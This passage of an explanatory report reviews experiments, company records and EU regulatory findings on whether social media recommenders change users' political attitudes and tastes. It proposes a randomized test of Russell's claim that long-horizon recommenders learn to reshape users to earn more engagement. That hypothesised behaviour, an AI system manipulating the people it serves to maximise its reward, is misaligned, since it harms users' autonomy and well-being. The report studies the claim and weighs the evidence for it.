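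The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days. The first three days provided a baseline. For the remaining seven, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
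| 95% confidence interval | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Anger while using the feed, on a 100-point scale | −5.05 | +5.13 |

Piccardi and colleagues estimate that the changes in warmth were as large as about three years of the long-term rise in polarization. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are less likely to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the final survey, which took place the day after the experiment ended. The study does not show whether the changes in warmth lasted beyond that day.

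The two groups' attitudes moved by similar amounts, although one had a far larger change in exposure. The extension added posts that matched the participant's political attitudes, which may have made those posts more persuasive. But the confidence intervals are so wide that the true effects could differ a lot. Northeastern University gives the same rounded result, about 2 degrees in each direction, for the version published in *Science* in 2025.

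In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X in a six-month study of 9,386 people around the 2024 election. They tested five alternatives to the platforms' rankings. Two promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible sources across the political spectrum. The other two replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or that a language model predicted would appeal to both parties.

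Across all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The largest individual effects were 0.044 for adding news and 0.042 for promoting constructive posts while demoting outrage. Neither support for political violence nor empathy for the other side changed significantly.

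Stray and colleagues' figure of 1.5 degrees is a change in the gap between the parties, while Piccardi and colleagues' 2.11 degrees is a change in warmth towards the other party alone, though Stray and colleagues describe the two results as similar. The newer experiment is larger and longer, so its estimate is probably the better guide to what a sustained change in ranking would do. That estimate could still be too low, since the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

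### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Those experiments show what happens when researchers change which posts people see. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of X's own ranking. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a reverse-chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one or the other and paid them to stay with it for about seven weeks.

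Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. The change seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Party loyalty and affective polarization did not change.

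Turning the algorithm off did not reverse the effect. Among the 3,759 people who already used it, those who switched to the chronological feed differed from those who kept the algorithm by about 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which was not statistically significant. This group was about three times as large as the group used to test turning the algorithm on, so a smaller sample cannot explain the lack of an effect.

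Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persisted because people had changed whom they followed. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts from political activists, and fewer from news organizations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would continue to see posts from those accounts. The effect could therefore persist because the feed's contents had changed, even if people responded to any given post as they had before.

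However, the experiment compared two groups that had chosen different feeds beforehand, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The difference between the groups remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other observed traits, but they acknowledge that personality could still play a part. To test persistence directly, researchers would have to switch new users to the algorithm for several weeks, switch them back, and survey them again.

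### Why some experiments found effects and others did not

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Users and length | Attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Reverse-chronological order instead of the algorithm | Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | No significant change |
| *Like-minded sources* | A third less like-minded content | 23,377 on Facebook, 3 months | No measurable change |
| *Untrustworthy sources* | About 70% less untrustworthy content | Facebook and Instagram, several months | No measurable change |
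| Piccardi and colleagues | Far fewer, or somewhat more, hostile posts | 1,256 on X, 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer, or 2.5 cooler, to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | 9,386 on three platforms, 6 months | Polarization down 0.027 standard deviations |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 1,206 on X, 7 weeks | Political views 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
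| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | 3,759 on X, 7 weeks | No significant change |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations. This is below the limit of 0.03 that Cunningham draws from the Meta experiments, so a real effect of that size could have gone undetected on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues could also have missed an effect that small on polarization and party loyalty when they switched the algorithm on. Their estimate was close to zero, but its reported P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.035.

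Effects this small require very large samples. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two groups needs about 1,600 people per group if the effect is 0.1 standard deviations and about 17,400 if it is 0.03. Surveying people before the experiment, or many times during it, reduces these numbers. A referee on *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, the paper on the Bluesky experiment, raised this problem at the planning stage. The referee noted that an earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found an effect on affective polarization of only 0.03 to 0.06, and that this was one of the larger results in the field.

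What the researchers changed also matters. Switching to a chronological feed alters many things at once, and their effects could cancel out. On Facebook, the switch exposed people to less incivility but more untrustworthy content. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility, and removed nearly all of them from the top of the feed.

The researchers also screened out people whose feeds had less than 5% political or social content, and the remaining participants' feeds averaged 32%. Political information and news made up only a small fraction of what people saw on Facebook in 2020, so the same algorithmic change would affect far fewer posts for a typical Facebook user than for these X users.

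Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that survey results on stable attitudes generally don't change in response to short-term changes in a product. Consistent with this, Gauthier and colleagues found that opinions about current events shifted but party loyalty did not. Unchanged polarization is therefore not evidence that an algorithm has no political influence.

Piccardi and colleagues found an effect after a week, while the three-month experiments on Facebook found none, so the length of the experiments explains little of the difference in results. Participants' earlier use of the algorithm may matter more, because most people in the Meta experiments had already used it for years. Turning it off for three months does not show what they would have believed if they had never used it.

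The evidence so far suggests that YouTube's recommendations have weak effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite studies of its algorithm that found little evidence of filter bubbles. Liu and colleagues (2025) ran experiments designed to resemble ordinary viewing and found that short exposure to one-sided recommendations had limited effects on polarization. Stray and colleagues caution that experiments on simulated platforms may not generalize to ordinary use.

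All these experiments also miss effects that occur only when a platform changes its algorithm for everyone. If outrage spreads less, politicians and journalists may produce less of it, and people may share fewer hostile posts with their friends. Experiments on individual users hold most of this fixed, so they could underestimate a ranking system's effect on society even if they correctly measure its effect on one user.

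### Whether changed users engage more

These experiments support the first condition for Russell's claim, that recommendations can change people, though the measured changes were mostly in feelings and opinions about politics. They do not show that any system's training rewarded such changes. Piccardi et al. and Stray et al. chose which posts to promote themselves. X's algorithm changed opinions, but it could have done so by promoting posts that got immediate responses, with no reward for what readers did later.

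The second condition is that changed users are more valuable to the platform. The evidence for this is indirect, and most of it does not support Russell's claim. Facebook's algorithm kept people on the platform much longer without detectably changing their politics, so most of that extra time probably did not depend on making users more extreme.

In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, showing people more hostile posts had no significant effect on how often they visited X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked or reshared posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on engagement and, at one week, too short to reveal one that builds slowly.

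Stray and colleagues' alternative rankings reduced polarization. Active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X, but fell by 0.37 on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit. If hostility made people more valuable to a platform, one would expect a less hostile feed to reduce their use, as it did on Facebook and Reddit but not on X. However, these figures don't separate the effect of changes in users from the effect of the different posts they saw.

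The result closest to supporting Russell is an asymmetry in Gauthier and colleagues' data. Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, while switching it off lowered engagement by only 0.06, a change that was not statistically significant. This would happen if the algorithm had already turned its regular users into people who engage more, even without it. But these users may have kept following accounts they enjoyed, or the two groups may have differed from the start. The confidence intervals also overlap, so the two effects may be the same size.

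A better test would have two stages. In the first, researchers would reduce hostile posts for one randomly chosen group and leave another group's feed unchanged. In the second, they would show both groups posts from the same pool in the same order and measure engagement. If the group with the ordinary feed then responded to 5.2% of posts and the group shown fewer hostile posts responded to 5.0%, that would mean the hostility people picked up in the first stage produced an extra 0.2 responses per 100 posts. Surveys would have to confirm that the groups' attitudes still differed, and the researchers would have to rule out other lasting differences, such as the accounts people followed.

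Such a result would show that an incentive to make people more hostile existed on that platform. Training would reveal it only if the recommender's horizon was long enough to include the extra responses.

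## Company records and the shortage of direct evidence

Companies hold most of the records that could settle whether a deployed recommender acts on an incentive to change its users. The reward definition and discount factor would show whether training counts users' later responses. The network's estimates of the value V(s′) would show which items get credit for later reward. Long experiments would help to show whether users with different histories still behave differently once they get the same feed. Outsiders rarely see any of these records. X has published its ranking code, but the weights don't show how users' tastes have changed.

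### What company papers measure

Companies publicly describe some of their long-horizon systems, but the main results they report are for engagement, satisfaction, return visits, conversions or sales, not taste. Satisfaction comes closest to measuring taste, but viewers may be more satisfied because the recommendations have improved or because their tastes have changed.

The Tencent and Meta researchers made different assumptions about whether recommendations affect users' interests, but neither team's main results test its assumption. A company deciding whether to launch a system needs to know whether more people come back, but it usually doesn't need to know why.

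A paper may also leave out the comparison that would isolate the effect of planning. In a comment on Freitas-Groff's post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, one reader became considerably more concerned after learning that Facebook had tried deep reinforcement learning for notifications. The reader argued that the system would, at least in theory, have an incentive to change users' preferences if its information about users was causally connected to those preferences. But the reader could not tell from Facebook's paper whether a myopic bandit would have worked as well.

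### Leaked documents and court records

Internal documents are better evidence of what people decided than of what a model learned. For example, the Facebook documents that reporters described in 2021 record how staff chose ranking weights and judged later changes. But staff can only write down what they noticed. If a network had learned that certain videos make users easier to retain, that information would be spread across its parameters, and employees could be unaware of it.

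A feed could therefore change users' tastes even if the company's emails show that no one intended it to. Conversely, an executive's demand for more time in the app is evidence of a motive, but it doesn't show that the feed changes tastes, because the engineers may have met the demand with faster loading or better videos.

Google's slides from the US government's antitrust case are unusually informative because people wrote the relevant objective by hand, so the slides show whether Google's choice of ads takes changes in users into account. A slide could not summarize a neural network's value estimates in the same way. To examine those estimates, a court would need the model and the data to run it on.

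Lawsuits over harm to young people have led to changes in products. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a multi-billion-dollar settlement in the United States, subject to court approval. Its terms include default time limits for teenagers and restrictions on late-night use, according to *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026). These limits would reduce how much teenagers see but would not change what the ranking models learn to maximize. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether such measures work.

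### European findings on recommender design

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives regulators a way to examine platforms' algorithms. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These companies must assess the risks their algorithms create and explain those algorithms to regulators, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The European Commission can open an investigation, issue a preliminary finding and then make a final decision, which can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission could presumably ask a platform for its recommender's reward and discount factor, though the answer might never become public.

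The companies do have to publish yearly risk assessments and independent audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026) built a searchable library of these documents and, in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, traced four topics through the 2026 filings of 12 services: guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI and scams. A recommender's training objective could matter to any of these topics, but it was not one of the four. Scott and Jahangir warn that the documents measure companies against the risks listed in the law and don't establish whether users are safe.

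The Commission has begun to penalize companies for assessments that neglect the recommender. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million after finding that Temu's assessment relied on general information about e-commerce. Temu had not examined whether its own recommender amplified illegal products, according to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

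In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breached the Digital Services Act. It used the company's internal data and documents, published research and interviews with experts. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026), features that constantly reward users with new content put them into "autopilot mode", which may lead to compulsive use. The Commission also said TikTok had disregarded signs of such use, including the time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*).

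Kuaishou also measured RLUR's success by app openings. The same measure can therefore count as a gain in an engineering paper and as a warning sign in a regulator's finding. In both cases, it doesn't show whether users developed a compulsive habit, acquired a new taste, or were offered a better choice of videos.

In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. Its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists their highly personalized recommenders alongside infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" and calls the legal basis contestable.

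That phrase could describe changes with different effects on the incentive to change users. Meta could reduce the weight on predicted comments, which would leave the system myopic and therefore without that incentive. Or it could rank posts by how satisfied each user is likely to be over the next month, which would depend less on engagement but give the recommender an incentive to change what satisfies people.

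The finding closest to Russell's claim came on November 6, 2026, when the European Commission objected to TikTok's "For You" feed itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect". In the Commission's account, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok had identified some of these problems in its risk assessments, but the Commission found that it had not analyzed them properly. According to Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, officials said that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender, and they knew of no earlier case elsewhere. TikTok can still respond before any final decision.

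A click predictor that updates on each user's latest behavior would produce the pattern the Commission describes, even if it were not rewarded for later clicks. The user's interests might not change either. Someone who is sad for a week may watch sad videos, get more of them and feel worse, while wanting the same things as before. The finding is evidence that a feed can harm people through repeated exposure, but it does not show whether TikTok's training rewards changing what they want.

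### What researchers can request

Outside researchers have lost some of their older sources of data. Boutopoulou notes that in 2023 X withdrew the free service through which academics could download posts, and that a year later Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool. In September 2026 a British taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

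Article 40 of the DSA was supposed to give researchers new ways to get data from platforms. They apply to the platform for public data and, under Article 40(4), to national regulators called Digital Services Coordinators for non-public data. Most of the platforms are based in Ireland, so the Irish regulator makes most of these decisions. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research center, says that Article 40(4) can cover personalized recommendation histories and internal documentation. Ulrike Klinger, of the University of Amsterdam, says it can also cover records of what people saw while scrolling.

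With company records of what people saw, researchers could distinguish a change in someone's feed from a change in how that person responds to it. They might also find the system's reward and discount factor stated in internal documentation.

The coordinators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The applications focused on risks such as illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, and most sought data from social media platforms. In mid-September the coordinators had still not approved any, according to Bruns's notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). So by then Article 40(4) had given researchers no data on any recommender's objective.

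Researchers applying for platform data must justify a request for data they have never seen. The European Commission's *FAQs DSA data access researchers* (2025) requires that the data be necessary and proportionate for studying a systemic risk. Platforms must publish catalogs of the data they hold, but Bruns's notes describe these as superficial, so researchers have to guess what exists. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026) describes a request for TikTok data that the Irish regulator refused after about 80 working days. The application failed five of seven criteria, in part because the team had not sufficiently justified the data and time frames it asked for.

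The law's focus on systemic risks could also exclude some of the best studies. According to Peers, these risks include harm to elections, public health, minors and mental well-being. A study of political content or body image would fit easily, but a study of whether a music service had changed people's taste in folk songs might not, even though it would be safer to run and could test the same mechanism. Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue for interpreting the access rules broadly.

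Access to public data works somewhat better, but it is less useful here because public posts contain no record of who saw them or why the system chose them. In a small, unrepresentative set of cases that Klinger cites, applicants waited an average of 69 days for a decision from X, 32 from TikTok and 13 from YouTube. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*, the Commission's decision against X settled some disputes. For example, platforms may not refuse researchers public data solely because they lack an institutional affiliation.

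Bruns notes that researchers have also asked for the results of platforms' own A/B tests. The results would be more valuable than most other data because the companies have already assigned users at random.

### The burden of proof

While direct evidence is scarce, people disagree about what to believe. An early dispute concerned the post *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, in which Vendrov and Nixon urged effective altruists to work on recommenders. They described the major systems as extremely addictive, with side effects that included damaged relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization.

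Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, checked the four sources behind that statement and was unconvinced. Two were news articles, one was a study of what people believed about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about phones reducing cognitive capacity, an effect that email might explain as well as recommenders. In October 2021, Vendrov and Nixon added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". They kept their conclusion because their main argument was that the work would also help with the alignment of more advanced AI.

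In online discussions in 2021, Shah argued more broadly that plausible stories count for very little on a question this complicated. Because billions of different people use these systems, Shah considered an untested theory only slightly better than a random guess and thought even medium-quality data should override it. The data Shah had seen did not favor the theory. Shah objected mainly to other people's confidence, and did not claim that recommenders were harmless.

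Shah treated a strong incentive as a reason to investigate, but others in the discussion treated it as evidence. One argued that the billions companies spend training systems to keep people on their platforms are reason enough for concern. Another found some of the untested theories plausible enough to believe until data contradicted them, but admitted to being very uncertain.

People's heavy use of recommenders makes the question more important, but it isn't evidence for either answer. Vendrov and Nixon estimated that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day on the big platforms, equivalent to 100 million people using them around the clock. If better recommenders improved that time by 1%, an assumed figure, the gain would be worth about a million years of healthy life every year. By the same arithmetic, a well-meant change that made the time 1% worse would lose as much. Shah made this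 point about interventions in general, arguing that without a clearly identified problem, nobody can be sure that a change to a recommender will help.

They also disagreed about what recommenders can do. Vendrov argued that those trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share, could carry out complex new sequences of actions. Shah thought that most such systems were better described as repeating what had worked before. Russell's claim could hold even under Shah's description, because a system that repeats whatever preceded more visits could still act on an incentive to change people if changing them was part of what had worked. Shah's description does make it less likely that recommenders will use elaborate strategies that no system has yet found by chance.

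Critics of recommenders have a better argument from secrecy than from scale. Shah agreed that people should lean towards worry if more information proved impossible or too expensive to get, but doubted that it would. Researchers have since studied polarization by rearranging feeds without a platform's help, and the effects they found were small. Outsiders still depend on companies and regulators for information about training objectives and value estimates. Shah's condition for worry is therefore closer to being met for the narrow claim about incentives than for the popular claims about harm. Secrecy makes the absence of evidence less reassuring, but it is not evidence that the systems act on the incentive, since a company would guard its ranking methods from competitors either way.

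### A decisive test

A platform could test the claim by randomly assigning users to two versions of the same recommender, one with a discount factor near 0 and one with a long horizon. Google and Pinterest ran similar tests of SlateQ and RecoMind, but neither reported measuring users' tastes.

The two versions should have the same inputs, reward and amount of exploration. Each should keep training on its own users' responses for several months, since a single round of training would allow only a one-step improvement. Engineers would also have to stop tuning either version by its retention results, because that would optimize even the myopic version for retention. Users with an unpersonalized feed would provide a baseline. Large platforms in the EU already have to offer a recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, according to Peers, so they would not need to build one.

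Researchers would measure tastes outside the platform before the experiment, at the end and about eight weeks later. They could ask people to rate unfamiliar films or songs, or to choose between free tickets to different events. During those eight weeks, everyone would get the same unpersonalized feed, because a personalized one would keep responding to what each person had watched earlier, as it did after the sleep-reminder campaign. The surveys should include people who have stopped using the service, because a change in who stays could otherwise look like a change in taste.

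The study would be modest in size for a large platform. If people's earlier and later answers had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answers would cut the sample needed to detect a difference of 0.03 standard deviations from about 17,400 people per group to about 8,900 (17,400 × (1 − 0.7²)). If only 5% of those invited completed every survey, the company would need to invite about 180,000 people per group, far fewer than the 40 million covered by Pinterest's test of RecoMind.

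An average could hide the system's effect on taste, because the system might move different people in opposite directions. Researchers should therefore decide in advance how much each taste is worth to the platform. Suppose each extra point in someone's rating of crime dramas brings 2 more plays a week, and each extra point for documentaries brings 0.5. Someone whose rating rises by 0.3 for crime dramas and falls by 0.2 for documentaries is then worth 0.5 more plays a week (0.3 × 2 − 0.2 × 0.5). If Russell's claim is right, the long-horizon version will raise this number more than the myopic one does.

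The remaining step is to examine the system's value estimates. Suppose the system predicts a 10% chance of a click on each of two videos, but estimates that one will lead to 4.2 discounted clicks and the other to 4.0. The difference of 0.2 comes entirely from predicted later clicks. Researchers would compare the estimates for thousands of such pairs, in which one video had changed viewers' tastes in an earlier randomized trial and the other had not.

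A higher estimate could still reflect what viewers learn rather than a change in taste, for instance if the favored video introduces them to a long series. Researchers could check this by looking at the estimates for people who already love crime dramas but have never heard of the series. These people could discover the series, but their taste for the genre has little room to grow. If the difference stayed at 0.2 for them, information would be the better explanation. If it vanished, a change in taste would fit better, although fans may also gain less from a new series because they already have plenty to watch.

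| Tastes after the experiment | Value estimates at equal immediate reward | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Same in all groups | Taste-changing items score no higher | No sign that the system changes tastes or has learned to value doing so |
| Both personalized versions change tastes equally | Taste-changing items score no higher | People change as a by-product of personalization |
| The long-horizon version moves people further towards tastes worth more to the platform | Taste-changing items score higher | The system acts on the incentive, as Russell claims |
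| The long-horizon version changes tastes more | Taste-changing items score no higher | People change as a side effect, perhaps because they spend more time on the service |
| Same in all groups | Taste-changing items score higher | Training has revealed the incentive, but the effect is too weak to matter or the estimates are wrong |

Google, Kuaishou, Tencent and Alibaba could run the test on systems they have deployed, and Meta and Pinterest on systems they have tried. For the result to be credible, academics would have to take part on better terms than in Meta's 2020 election project, with access to the model as well as the survey answers. Regulators could get part of the evidence without an experiment by asking a platform for its value estimates. Researchers could not use Article 40 to run the experiment themselves, because it gives them access to data but not the power to change what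 users see.

Researchers could also build their own recommender on a network such as Bluesky. With a few thousand volunteers, they could learn how easily tastes change, but a long-horizon learner would probably have too little data to discover how to change them.

A negative result would apply only to the horizon tested. An experiment with a horizon as short as Meta's could not show what the same network would do with a horizon of a year.
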